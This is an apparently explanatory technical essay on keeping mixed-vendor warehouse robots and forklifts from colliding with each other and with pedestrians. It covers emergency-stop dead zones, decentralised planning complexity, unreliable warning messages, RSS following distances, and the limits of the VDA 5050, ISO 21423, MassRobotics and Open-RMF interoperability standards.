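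Stopping every vehicle at once can cause collisions. *Mitigating Emergency Stop Collisions in AGV Fleets in Case of Control Failure* (Ogorelysheva, 2024) notes that an emergency stop usually shuts vehicles down immediately, after which some types may move uncontrollably and collide. Differences in braking alone can cause this. In the NIST tests described earlier, coasting to a halt took about half a metre more than active braking, so a coasting vehicle will hit a braking vehicle ahead of it if the gap between them is smaller than that.

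Ogorelysheva compared three ways to deal with collisions between vehicles during an emergency stop. One lets the vehicles continue on their planned routes until they can all stop without colliding. Another prepares several alternative routes without taking emergency stops into account. The most thorough checks for possible stop collisions during planning and avoids them. Letting vehicles drive on may prevent a collision between them, but it is hard to defend if somebody pressed the button because a person was about to be run over. ISO does allow a predetermined shutdown sequence, but the stop must not create additional hazards or impair functions such as the release of trapped people. All three approaches require knowing every vehicle's route, and no single vendor has that information on a floor shared by several vendors.

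### Closing off only part of the floor

A site could instead stop only the robots near the trouble. Ogorelysheva and colleagues developed this approach in their October 2026 study of what they call dead zones. As noted earlier, it relies on the robots' original routes being collision-free.

The study models the floor as a grid on which robots move at most one cell per time step. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same time, or if they swap neighbouring cells. A dead zone is defined by a rectangle of cells and the time at which the system announces it. It has no end time, and a robot inside it must stay there, because the cause of the trouble may be unknown and the robot itself may be faulty. The study assumes the zone covers less than 1% of the floor.

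In the basic strategy, robots whose routes miss the zone carry on. A robot whose route crosses the zone drives on until it enters, then stops there permanently. This is safe for the rest of the fleet almost by definition, but the guarantee does not cover collisions inside the zone. The model also contains no people. If someone is mopping up a spill in the zone, the basic strategy sends robots towards that person, who then relies on the robots' own scanners for protection.

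In the escape strategy, a robot outside the zone goes around it counterclockwise, along the ring of cells just outside its edge, and then rejoins its old route. For a zone of w by h cells, the ring has

P = 2(w + h) + 4

cells, which is 8 for a single-cell zone and 16 for a zone of 3 by 3. Robots that are too close to turn away, or whose detour would change their timing by more than the permitted limit, fall back on the basic strategy.

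The proof that escaping robots do not collide uses a limit on how far a detour can take a robot from its planned position. After m steps on the ring, the robot is at most P − m cells from the point where it joined, since it could complete the loop in that many steps. On its original route it would be at most m cells from that point, so it is at most P cells from its planned position. The same limit holds after it rejoins its route, because it is then at most P steps early or late. Two escaping robots can therefore be at most 2P cells closer together than planned. If the plan always keeps them at least 2P + 1 cells apart, they can never be in the same cell. A separate argument about timing rules out swaps.

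The conditions are strict. There can be only one zone at a time, no larger than a size fixed in advance. Robots on the ring must move at constant speed without waiting, and their routes can't be replanned during the escape. Planning and communication must take negligible time. The whole ring must also be free, which would rarely be the case around a zone in a 3 m aisle between racks. The researchers leave narrow corridors to future work.

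They tested the strategies in simulation on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, with 30 runs of 1,000 steps for each configuration. They also tried the escape strategy with less distance between robots than the proof requires. With a maximum of 15 robots, the results were roughly these:

| Strategy | Minimum distance, 1×1 and 3×3 zone | Jobs finished, 1×1 and 3×3 zone | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole fleet | none | 50 and 50 | Assumed to stop in place |
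| Basic dead zone | none | 210 and 210 | Yes, outside the zone |
| Escape, full distance | 17 and 33 cells | 74 and 38 | Yes |
| Escape, P + 1 cells | 9 and 17 cells | 120 and 75 | No; no collisions occurred |
| Escape, P/2 cells | 4 and 8 cells | 160 and 125 | No; collisions in 3% of runs with 25 robots |

The basic strategy usually lost one or two robots per run, while the escape strategies lost at most the one that was already inside the zone. But keeping the full distance severely limits how many robots can use the grid. With 17 cells between robots, only five or six could use it at once, however many were waiting. The 3% is a single run out of 30. Even 30 runs without a collision in one configuration are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 10%, so the absence of collisions at P + 1 cells is encouraging but does not prove that the distance is safe.

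The comparison with stopping the whole fleet also looks more favourable to the proven escape strategy than it would on most sites, because the stopped fleet in the simulation never restarts. It finishes about 50 jobs and loses about 175, so an undisturbed fleet would finish about 225. A fleet that stopped and restarted could stand still for two thirds of the run and still match the 74 jobs completed under the proven escape strategy with the smallest zone. The extra distance reduces throughput every day, even when nothing goes wrong. For a site that can clear a fault within minutes, the basic strategy or a short full stop looks better.

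The study's result is hard to apply to a mixed site mainly because it assumes one central planner. The planner knows every route before the robots set off, keeps every pair of robots far enough apart, and has every robot respond to the same announcement by the same rule. If vendors A and B each had such a planner, each could prove its own fleet safe. But A's planner would keep its forklifts 17 cells only from one another, not from B's robots, because it does not have B's routes. The researchers note that their proof works equally well for clockwise detours. A could therefore choose counterclockwise and B clockwise, both with a valid proof, and their robots could meet head-on while going around the same spill. If only A's system received the announcement, B's robots would drive straight through the zone.

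### When one vendor changes its software

A software update from one vendor may undo any arrangement the integrator made during installation, such as having both vendors' robots pass on the right.

An update can create a hazard even if it makes the updated robot safer. Suppose vendor B improves its robot's braking from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s². From 2 m/s, the robot now stops in 1.40 m instead of 1.93 m, which is safer for anyone who steps in front of it. But the forklift driver behind it still needs 4.33 m to stop, and so must now keep a gap of 2.93 m instead of 2.40 m. In its own tests, B would measure the shorter stopping distance but not the larger gap the driver needs.

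Avoidance rules are just as sensitive to changes in another vendor's robots. If A's robots make the whole correction because B's used to hold their course, an update that makes B's robots avoid others too produces the overcorrection in the table of shares. Larger protective fields on B's robots would make them stop more often, which would lengthen A's queues. In the study that replayed recorded traffic to choose a field size, traffic varied considerably between the two robot cells examined. A new route for another vendor's robots could change the traffic around one cell in the same way, and the recordings would then no longer match it.

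If three vendors each release an update every quarter, a site gets 12 updates a year. Each update affects how that vendor's robots behave towards the other two fleets, which means 24 pairwise retests a year. The site operator could refuse or delay updates, but might then be running robots with faults that the vendor has already fixed.

The Machinery Regulation gives integrators some help in noticing software changes. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, but only to demonstrate compliance on a reasoned request from a national authority. An integrator could therefore compare the versions on the floor with those used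 in the last joint test and see that vendor B has changed something. But the integrator would have to ask B or watch the robots to learn that B's robots now pass on the left.

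## Why separate observations make safe coordination hard

Even if one engineer wrote the software for both vendors' robots at the crossing, so that their rules no longer clashed, each robot would still have to act on its own sensor data. The forklift has to do the same thing whenever its aisle looks clear, whether or not somebody is walking behind the racking. Computer scientists have worked out how much harder this makes planning, and when robots don't need each other's observations.

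### The crossing as a planning problem

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which agents act in steps towards a common goal while each receives its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines it for two agents, here the forklift and vendor B's robot.

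| Part | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, one of which is the starting state | Positions and speeds of the forklift, B's robot and the pedestrian |
| A₁, A₂ | Each agent's possible actions | Keep going, slow down or stop |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | How likely the pedestrian is to hurry forward if B's robot comes close |
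| R | The reward for each step, which both agents share | A small loss for delay, a very large one for hitting somebody |
| Ω₁, Ω₂ | What each agent can observe | For the forklift, "aisle clear" or "something ahead" |
| O | The probability of each pair of observations | How likely the forklift is to get "aisle clear" while B's robot detects a person |
| T | The number of steps, or horizon | 20 half-second steps |
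| K | A target for the expected total reward | The performance the site operator wants |

An agent's policy gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received. The planning question is whether any pair of policies reaches the target K. Assuming a single shared reward is already optimistic for a mixed site, because vendor A has little reason to care about delays to vendor B's robot.

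Bernstein and colleagues proved that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess the right answer and only had to check it. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A central planner that observes the whole state needs only polynomial time.

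Coordination is hard when each robot must act on its own observations because the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. If each robot has two possible observations and two possible actions, then over five steps it can have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different observation histories, including the empty one at the start. A policy picks an action for each history, so there are 2³¹, or about 2 billion, policies for each robot and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies for two robots. Over ten steps, the number of policies for one robot has 308 digits. A central planner that observes the state can ignore the histories. It starts at the last step, finds the best pair of actions for each state and works backwards, so doubling the number of steps doubles the computation.

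The result holds even when the two robots' observations together always reveal the whole state, so that nothing is hidden from both. The forklift's best action after "aisle clear" depends on what B's robot will do in every situation where the forklift's aisle looks clear, and the best action for B's robot depends in turn on what the forklift will do. The proof expresses this mutual dependence as a puzzle about tiling a huge grid. Each agent has to name the tile for one square without learning which square the other agent got, and neighbouring tiles must match. The agents can be sure of matching only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole grid beforehand.

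The theorem concerns the best possible policies in the worst case. It rules out a general program that could efficiently compute the best joint behaviour for any robots on any site. A particular crossing may still be small enough to solve, and a rule such as "always crawl past blind corners" is easy to find and safe, though slow.

Designers can also make the problem easier by letting the robots communicate. If the robots' combined observations reveal the state and they share them instantly at every step, they face only the central planner's problem. Bernstein and colleagues mention an older algorithm that is practical even when the shared information arrives one step late. Another algorithm lets agents share only every few steps, but the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with the time between exchanges.

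A mixed site is harder than the theorem's version in one respect, because vendor A has to write the forklift's policy without seeing vendor B's. In the theorem, a single planner chooses both policies in advance, so each can allow for the other.

### Agreement over an unreliable link

Two robots approaching a blind crossing have to agree on which one slows down. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why two parties can never both become certain of such an agreement by exchanging messages that may get lost.

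In their theory, a machine knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation compatible with what the machine has recorded. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone with all the members' information would know it. The danger at the crossing is distributed knowledge, because B's robot has detected the pedestrian and the forklift has recorded its own speed and route. Common knowledge is much stronger, because it requires that everyone know the fact, that everyone know that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

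The classic illustration is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camped on separate hills win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without a reply. General B replies, but realises that A will attack only if the reply arrives, so he wants confirmation of that too, and every confirmation needs another in turn.

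The proof that no number of messages is enough goes by induction. With no messages delivered, B does not know that A wants to attack. Now suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message has to attack without finding out whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

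Guaranteed delivery does not fully solve the problem if the delay is uncertain. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either at once or after ε seconds. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, so A and B never reach common knowledge.

But the generals' problem is hard because attacking alone is disastrous, whereas the forklift can safely slow down after a warning even if B's robot never finds out. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to warnings. It matters when the robots divide up roles, though a careful design can still make the failures harmless. If B's robot offers to wait, and the forklift goes through at full speed only after receiving the offer, a lost message leaves both robots waiting. If the forklift instead announces that it is going first and then goes, a lost message can cause a collision.

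The offer also needs a time limit, or B's robot might wait forever. The robot could promise to wait until a stated time, and the forklift would enter only if it could get through before then. This requires roughly synchronised clocks. If the clocks agree to within 0.1 s, a forklift travelling at 2 m/s needs an extra margin of 0.2 m.

Halpern and Moses also point out that agreement can be reached with high probability. If each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, independently of the others, three copies will all be lost about once in 8,000 attempts. At a blind corner, though, the losses may not be independent, because the same steel racking could block all three.

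### What a warning is worth

Suppose that at one crossing in every 1,000, a person is about to step out in front of the forklift. Hitting the person counts as a loss of 1,000 units. Slowing down counts as a loss of 2 units and always prevents the collision. These odds are far worse than any real site would accept, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

If a robot doesn't know whether a person is in its path, driving fast has an expected penalty of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and slowing down has a penalty of 2. The robot minimizes its expected penalty by driving fast every time, which means it hits one person per 1,000 crossings on average.

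Now suppose B's robot sends a warning whenever it detects somebody, and 95% of the warnings arrive. The forklift slows only when it gets one. The expected cost falls to

0.001 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1,000) ≈ 0.052

so the warnings save about 0.95 units per crossing. Almost all of the remaining cost comes from the 5% of warnings that get lost.

False alarms add less to the average loss than one might expect. If B's robot sends a warning at a share f of the empty crossings, slowing unnecessarily adds 0.999 × f × 2. At f = 10%, the total average loss is about 0.25. More than 99 in 100 warnings are then false, but the forklift should still slow. Slowing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a person exceeds 2 in 1,000, and a warning raises that chance to about 9 in 1,000. The forklift would do better to ignore the warnings only if false alarms occurred at more than about 47% of empty crossings.

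Coverage matters much more. We assumed in the calculation that B's robot can always see the side aisle. If it can see the aisle during only one crossing in five, the expected cost is 0.81, not far below the figure without warnings.

### Why silence does not mean "clear"

If the warning system works and the forklift receives no warning, the chance that a person is there falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But if the radio has failed, the forklift also receives no warning, and the chance is still 1 in 1,000.

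In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) explain that a receiver that hears nothing can conclude there is no problem if the sender and the link are both reliable and the sender must report any problem. If the sender or the link can fail, the receiver can conclude only that there is no problem or that something has failed. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) adds that a sender that never sends anything conveys no information by its silence. This applies to a robot with no compatible interface, which is silent at every crossing, whatever its sensors detect.

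Treating the absence of a warning as "clear" can make a site more dangerous than it was without warnings. At a busier corner, where a person is about to step out at one crossing in 200, driving fast has an expected penalty of 5 and slowing has a penalty of 2. A forklift without information therefore slows every time and hits nobody. With warnings, it could drive fast whenever it receives none, which cuts the expected penalty from 2 to about 0.26. If its receiver then fails unnoticed, it drives fast every time and hits one person per 200 crossings.

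A second observer can help. Goren and Moses show that if at most f senders can fail, silence from f + 1 of them means "clear", as long as each would have reported a problem if it were working. Two sensors watching the side aisle would be enough if only one could fail. But Goren and Moses's model assumes reliable links, and the failure of a shared power supply could disable both sensors at once.

The safer arrangement reverses the message, so the forklift slows unless it receives a fresh "clear". This fits a principle that Goren and Moses use: if a condition must hold whenever an agent takes an action, the agent must know that it holds before acting. If 95% of messages arrive, the forklift slows for every pedestrian and at 5% of empty crossings. The expected cost is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.10. The options for the original corner compare as follows.

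| Rule for the forklift | Expected cost per crossing | People hit |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive fast | 1 | 1 in 1,000 crossings |
| Always slow down | 2 | None |
| Slow on a warning | 0.052 | 1 in 20,000 crossings |
| Slow on a warning, with 10% false alarms | 0.25 | 1 in 20,000 crossings |
| Slow unless "clear" arrives | 0.10 | None, if "clear" is always true |

Slowing on a warning has the lowest cost of the rules, about half that of waiting for "clear". But a forklift using this rule at 100 such crossings a day would hit somebody every 200 days on average. Safety standards do not allow that risk in exchange for less delay. The stopping rule in ISO 3691-4, for example, applies regardless of what the stops cost. A warning can therefore add protection at a speed that is already acceptable without it. If a higher speed is acceptable only because of a message, the message has to be as reliable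 as a safety function, and a link that loses one warning in 20 is far too unreliable for that.

Waiting for "clear" works well only if a sender is always there. If B's robot covers the side aisle for only one crossing in five, the forklift slows at nearly all the others, and the expected cost rises to 1.62. A fixed sensor at the corner would suit this rule better than a passing robot. The sender must also be right about the whole area the forklift is about to enter, including places that B's robot cannot see.

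### Guarantees that need no live messages

Vehicles get through blind junctions mostly without sending each other messages. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers because they all learned it beforehand. Robots can also have common knowledge of rules if their vendors install the same ones before the robots enter the site. The reciprocal avoidance rule described earlier works this way, but only if both robots use it.

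Robots that stop until they receive permission need a message, but they need not share what they observe. The VDA 5050 interface supports a version of this. This method is safe if a robot stays stopped when a message is lost, only one party grants permission for each junction, and every vehicle obeys. With two unconnected fleet controls, each could give its own robot permission to enter the same junction.

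The best-developed set of rules for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by test driving. Showing that a car causes a fatal accident less than once in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

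Under RSS, a vehicle without priority at a junction must be able to stop before it enters the other vehicle's route. The vehicle with priority can drive normally, but must still brake for a vehicle already in its way if it has room. Each vehicle must also allow for hidden traffic, but may assume that a hidden vehicle keeps to a reasonable speed for its route. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every vehicle follows the rules.

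If a site gave the main aisle priority, vendor B's robot would have to approach slowly enough to stop, and the forklift could cross at full speed without the two exchanging messages. This works only if both vendors use the same priorities and speed limits. If B's robots instead give priority to whoever comes from the right, and B's robot comes from the right, neither robot yields.

RSS also gives a safe distance for following another vehicle:

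d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is its minimum braking rate afterward. B is the front vehicle's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, made with a theorem prover, that cars following this part of RSS do not collide along their direction of travel.

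The value of B has to come from the other vendor. Suppose two robots are travelling at 2 m/s, with the 0.3 s reaction time and 1.5 m/s² braking used earlier. Both are already at top speed, so neither can accelerate. The rear robot needs a gap of 0.60 m. If the update described earlier raises the front robot's braking to 2.5 m/s², the rear robot needs 1.13 m. If the front robot braked that hard at the old gap, the rear robot would hit it at about 1.2 m/s, even though the rear robot's software followed the rule exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front vehicle brakes harder than assumed, and want regulators to set the values.

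In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved guarantees that require less cooperation. Under "passive safety", a robot always stops before anything hits it. The robot needs to assume only a top speed for the other machine, even if that machine drives straight at it without braking. If every machine followed this rule, none would collide. But a passively safe robot can stop in the middle of the crossing and be hit by a forklift that has no room left to brake. "Passive friendly" safety prevents this by also leaving the other machine enough room to stop, which requires figures for that machine's braking and reaction time.

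The less a robot can assume about the other machine, the more space it generally needs. These distances are for a robot travelling at 2 m/s:

| What the robot assumes about the other machine | Distance needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Drives ahead at 2 m/s and brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s² | 0.60 m | No rear-end collision |
| Drives ahead at 2 m/s and brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s² | 1.13 m | No rear-end collision |
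| May stop dead | 1.93 m | No rear-end collision |
| Approaches head-on at 2 m/s and brakes just as the robot does | 3.87 m | Both stop in time |
| Approaches at up to 2 m/s and may never brake | 5.20 m | The robot has stopped before any impact |
| Approaches at up to 2 m/s and starts braking only after the robot has stopped | 7.13 m | Both can stop in time |

Vendors can achieve a great deal by exchanging a few figures in advance, such as top speeds, braking limits and priorities. These figures are hazard information too, but they change only when a vendor changes its robot. A robot that lacks them can still follow others safely by staying its full stopping distance of 1.93 m behind them. At that gap, about 40% fewer robots 1.5 m long would fit in a moving queue than at a gap of 0.60 m.

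No vendor can publish a braking limit for the pedestrian, who also may not follow the priority rule. If the main aisle has priority over people on foot, then under RSS the forklift can assume that nobody hidden will step out in front of it. If someone steps out too late for it to stop, the forklift still hits them, even though it is not responsible under the model. If people on foot have priority, the forklift has to slow to about 0.5 m/s at the corner, as calculated earlier, even when the side aisle is empty. To slow down only when someone is there, the forklift needs a message from something that can see into the side aisle.

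## What the communication standards carry and leave out

A warning from vendor B's robot can help vendor A's forklift only if both machines' software can read it. Three standards and one software project offer shared formats. VDA 5050 connects robots of any make to a single fleet control system. ISO 21423, an international standard from October 2026, covers communication among robots, fleet managers and building equipment. The MassRobotics standard of 2021 lets robots report their position and status to other vendors' software. Open-RMF is free software that coordinates the routes of several fleets. VDA 5050 is very detailed but has no dedicated field for the position of a person a robot has detected.

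### Orders and reports in VDA 5050

VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) sets out the current version, 3.0.0. Robots and fleet control exchange messages over a wireless network through a broker, a server that passes each message to its subscribers.

| Message | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fleet control | Robot | For each job and each extension of its route |
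| Instant action | Fleet control | Robot | When something must happen at once, such as a pause |
| State | Robot | Fleet control | On certain events, and at least every 30 s |
| Visualization (optional) | Robot | Display software | At a rate the integrator chooses |
| Connection | Robot or broker | Fleet control | When the robot connects or drops out |
| Factsheet | Robot | Fleet control | During setup or on request |
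| Zone set (optional) | Fleet control | Robot | When the rules for an area change |
| Response (optional) | Fleet control | Robot | When the robot has asked for permission |

Under VDA 5050, robots don't send messages to each other. The standard also doesn't cover links between fleet controls, so vendors A and B could both use it with separate controls and still exchange nothing.

Suppose the site in the example puts both vendors' robots under one fleet control. The forklift's order lists points along the main aisle and the segments between them, and fleet control marks each one as released or not. The forklift may drive only on the released part and must stop at the last released point unless an update releases more. Fleet control can release the route up to a point just before the crossing and hold back the rest until B's robot has cleared it. If the update arrives before the forklift has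 to brake, it loses no time.

As it drives, the forklift reports its progress, errors and operating mode in state messages, usually with its position and speed. A robot that plans its own path must also report that path and its estimated arrival times at nearby points. These describe the robot's planned movement precisely, but only fleet control receives them.

The factsheet has fields for some of the figures needed to calculate safe following distances, including the robot's top speed and maximum deceleration. The deceleration figure applies at maximum load, but a robot may brake harder when empty. The safe-distance formula needs the hardest possible braking of the robot in front, so a gap based on the factsheet could be too short. The factsheet has no field for reaction time. It does have one for software versions, so fleet control could request every robot's factsheet each morning and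 alert the integrator when a vendor has changed something.

### Can a robot report a person?

At the crossing, B's robot detects the pedestrian and slows. The safety part of its state message has only two entries: the type of any active emergency stop, and a yes or no for whether something is inside the protective field. The pedestrian is still a few steps ahead, outside the field, so the second entry stays at "no".

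A robot also doesn't have to send a new state message when it slows down. The next message may come up to 30 s later, unless the robot passes a point on its route or the integrator has set a shorter interval. That message might show a lower speed but would not include the reason.

If the robot gets close enough to an obstruction to make a protective stop, the entry changes to "yes" and the robot must send a message. Fleet control can then estimate the obstruction's location from the robot's position, but it can't determine from the message whether the obstruction is a person, a pallet or one of A's forklifts.

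A vendor could use other parts of the interface to report more. The state message has room for free-form information, but VDA allows fleet control to use this only for display and debugging, not for decisions. Vendors can also define their own error types. Vendor B could create one for a detected person and include the person's position, but somebody would have to program fleet control to handle it. VDA also defines a standard action for detecting objects, with loads, charging spots and free parking positions as examples. The robot performs this action as part of a job, rather than continuously watching for people.

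Even with a custom error type, A's forklift would not receive B's report. Fleet control would have to turn the report into an instruction for the forklift, such as a pause. If each of the two transmissions takes 0.2 s and fleet control needs 0.1 s to decide, the forklift travels another metre at 2 m/s before it receives the command, and then needs up to 1.93 m to stop. If B's robot also has a minimum interval of one second between state messages, the forklift could travel another 2 m. A warning sent this way is useful only if B's robot detects the pedestrian early.

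Slowing every robot near the crossing takes longer still. Fleet control is not allowed to edit an existing set of zones, so it has to send a new set that includes a speed limit there, then a separate command to activate it. This is fast enough for a spill that will take ten minutes to mop up, but too slow for someone about to step out of an aisle. For a spill, fleet control can also declare a blocked zone, which robots must not enter and where any robot already inside must stop. This is safer for the person mopping than the basic dead-zone strategy described earlier, which lets robots drive into the zone before they stop.

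### When the connection fails

VDA 5050 uses best-effort delivery for every message except the connection message, meaning the sender transmits each message once and the messaging protocol does not confirm that it arrived. The underlying network layer normally resends lost packets, so messages tend to be delayed rather than lost while a connection lasts. Messages to a robot that has dropped off the network are usually lost. Fleet control can detect a lost order and resend it, because the robot's state message identifies the last order update the robot accepted.

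A robot that loses its connection keeps driving to the end of the released part of its route and stops there. Under VDA 5050, fleet control cannot take back a released segment because the radio link is unreliable, so it has to assume that the robot has already driven it. Fleet control can try to cancel the order, but the command may not arrive.

The length of route that fleet control releases at a time therefore affects safety. If it releases 100 m at once and the connection then fails, the forklift can drive for 50 s, through the crossing, without receiving a command to pause. If the released part ends before the crossing, the forklift stops before reaching it. Both choices comply with VDA 5050.

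Fleet control may also be slow to detect that a robot has disconnected. Under the messaging protocol, the broker waits one and a half times an agreed interval before it treats a robot that has stopped sending messages as disconnected. With an interval of 10 s, the wait is 15 s, during which the forklift could travel 30 m.

### Permission to enter a junction

Version 3.0 also introduced release zones, which a robot may enter only with permission from fleet control. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must stay out, even if its order includes points inside the zone. A lost message therefore causes a delay rather than a collision, as with the "clear" message discussed earlier.

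A robot's permission to use a junction can expire at a stated time, and fleet control can revoke it. The revocation might get lost, so fleet control must treat the permission as valid, and keep other robots out of the junction, until the robot confirms that it has given up the permission.

The forklift could still cause trouble at the crossing if its permission runs out while it is inside the zone. By default it stops, which would leave it standing in the middle of the junction. The integrator can have it continue or leave the zone instead.

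The other detail matters when a worker takes over the forklift's steering. A robot normally removes its zone request from its state message after leaving the zone, but when a person takes over, it must remove the request even if it is still inside. Fleet control software that checked only the request would treat the junction as free and could send B's robot in. The same state message shows that the robot has changed its operating mode, and VDA notes that fleet control can keep tracking its position. Developers of fleet control software have to remember to check both the mode and the position.

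Not every robot supports zones. A release zone at the crossing would keep the two robots apart but would not protect the pedestrian, because fleet control could give the forklift permission to enter as soon as no other robot was there.

### MassRobotics and ISO 21423

MassRobotics, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, took a different approach. Its standard lets robots share information without putting them under a common control. According to Kap Choi, a sales manager at the vehicle-navigation company BlueBotics, each robot shares:

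- its identity, maker, model and dimensions
- its location, speed and direction
- whether it is active and available
- its future destination
- the time at which it collected the data.

Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* reports that the group put this data into a setup message and a status message. Vendors do not have to share their maps, so another vendor's software can use a reported location only if someone has arranged for both vendors' systems to measure from the same origin. VDA 5050 requires a common coordinate system for each project.

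The list contains nothing about people a robot has detected. But people can report their own positions through mobile devices, according to MassRobotics. If the pedestrian at the crossing carried such a device, vendor A's software could learn where they were even with no robot nearby. The software would get no signal from a visitor without a device or a worker whose device had a flat battery, so it could not treat an empty map as proof that the aisle was clear.

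ISO 21423 began with similar aims. The British trade association MTA circulated the proposal for comment in 2023. The proposal's list of data to share, which includes reports from people with mobile devices, closely follows the MassRobotics description. TechNewsWorld lists the core data as location, speed, direction, health and availability for tasks.

ISO (2026) published the finished standard on 14 October. It covers communication between any combination of robots, fleet managers and other equipment, such as lifts, alarms, automatic doors and business software. The two unconnected fleet controls in the example could therefore use it to exchange data with each other. VDA 5050 does not provide for this exchange.

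ISO limits the standard to workplaces where the people are working-age adults and the public is not expected. It also excludes medical uses and public roads. The standard therefore does not cover delivery robots on a pavement or robots in a hospital corridor with patients and visitors.

### Open-RMF

Open-RMF grew out of a project for hospitals in Singapore. It works on top of the vendors' fleet controls and does not replace them. An adapter for each fleet submits its robots' planned routes, with times, to a shared schedule. The software checks the schedule for places where two robots would be too close. If it finds one, the adapters propose alternative routes and the software picks a compatible combination.

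How well Open-RMF can coordinate fleets depends on how much control each vendor allows. Some fleets accept whole routes from outside, some accept only commands to pause and resume, and some only report where their robots are. Open-RMF can work around a fleet that only reports positions by having the other fleets give way. Its developers allow only one such fleet in a shared space, because if two met, neither would respond to a request to yield. An optional package accepts reports of obstacles, including people detected by cameras, and can close nearby lanes or slow traffic in them.

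Open-RMF may become compatible with ISO 21423. In December 2025, the interoperability group at Open-RMF's parent organisation met to discuss the standard's draft and planned to align its work with the draft, according to Open Robotics' *Discussion on ISO draft on mobile robot interoperability* (2025).

The four differ most in what they convey about surroundings and intention:

| | Surroundings | Machine state | Intention | Past incidents |
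|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDA 5050 | Whether something is in the protective field | Position, mode, active errors, load, battery, emergency stop | Remaining route; planned path and arrival times if the robot plans its own path | None |
| ISO 21423 (core data) | None | Location, speed, direction, health | Availability for tasks | None |
| MassRobotics | Positions of people who carry a device | Location, speed, direction, whether active | Destination | None |
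| Open-RMF | Obstacles, with an optional package | Whatever each fleet reports | Planned routes with times | None |

None of the standards is designed to pass on information about past incidents. Under VDA 5050, fleet control can command a robot to save a log, but it receives only the log's name. A site operator could still build a useful record by storing the robots' state messages. If vendor A's forklifts and vendor B's robots both made frequent protective stops at the same crossing, a count of stops by location would show the pattern, whereas each vendor's own logs would show only that vendor's stops.

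### Why the standards leave safety out

According to VDA, VDA 5050 contains no safety requirements and should not be treated as a safety standard. It explicitly excludes cybersecurity and the logic for routing, priority, congestion and deadlocks, although fleet control is still expected to detect and resolve deadlocks. It also does not divide responsibility for planning, operation, maintenance or safety among site operators, integrators, vehicle makers and fleet control providers.

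ISO says of ISO 21423, "This document is not safety-related; there are no safety requirements." The standard also excludes navigation requirements. Choi writes that robots using the MassRobotics standard still need separate navigation and safety systems. The equivalent mining standard for driverless haul trucks leaves the details of machine safety to suppliers, according to iTeh Standards' *Autonomous system and fleet management system interoperability*.

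One reason is that these standards had a different purpose. The proposal MTA circulated describes robots from different vendors blocking each other until a person intervenes, and lifts that each serve only one vendor's robots. It presents both as problems of availability and efficiency, and excludes safety requirements from the start.

There is also a good engineering reason to leave safety functions out of the standards. A robot should be able to stop for a person when the network is down, so these functions cannot depend on best-effort messages. Safety-rated communication exists, but it needs additional checks for lost, late and corrupted messages, which would make a common standard harder for vendors to adopt. KIT, which leads the technical work on VDA 5050, says that robots must meet local safety standards separately.

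The communication standards leave safety to machine standards such as ISO 3691-4, which mostly deal with one machine at a time and largely leave out interactions between machines. An integrator could therefore buy robots that comply with both kinds of standard and still have the hazard at the crossing.

VDA 5050 already has fields for emergency stops and protective-field violations, although it isn't a safety standard. A field for a detected person could work the same way, so keeping safety requirements out of the standard doesn't explain why that field is missing either. As explained earlier, warnings about detected people can add protection as long as nobody raises the robots' speeds because of them.

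### Who decides which robot goes first

Andrew O'Shei (2026), a software developer and lecturer, raises a related objection in *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets*, arguing that a common format for position and status does not settle which robot yields. Vendors could use the standard only to export data and keep traffic management inside their own closed platforms. For O'Shei, the test is whether vendors let other companies' robots negotiate routes directly.

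ISO 21423 excludes navigation, which supports this objection. If both fleet managers at the crossing exchange perfect data on position and speed, each can predict that the robots will meet, but both might still tell their robots to wait, or both might tell them to go. The vendors need to agree on a priority rule in advance or have one party grant permission to cross.

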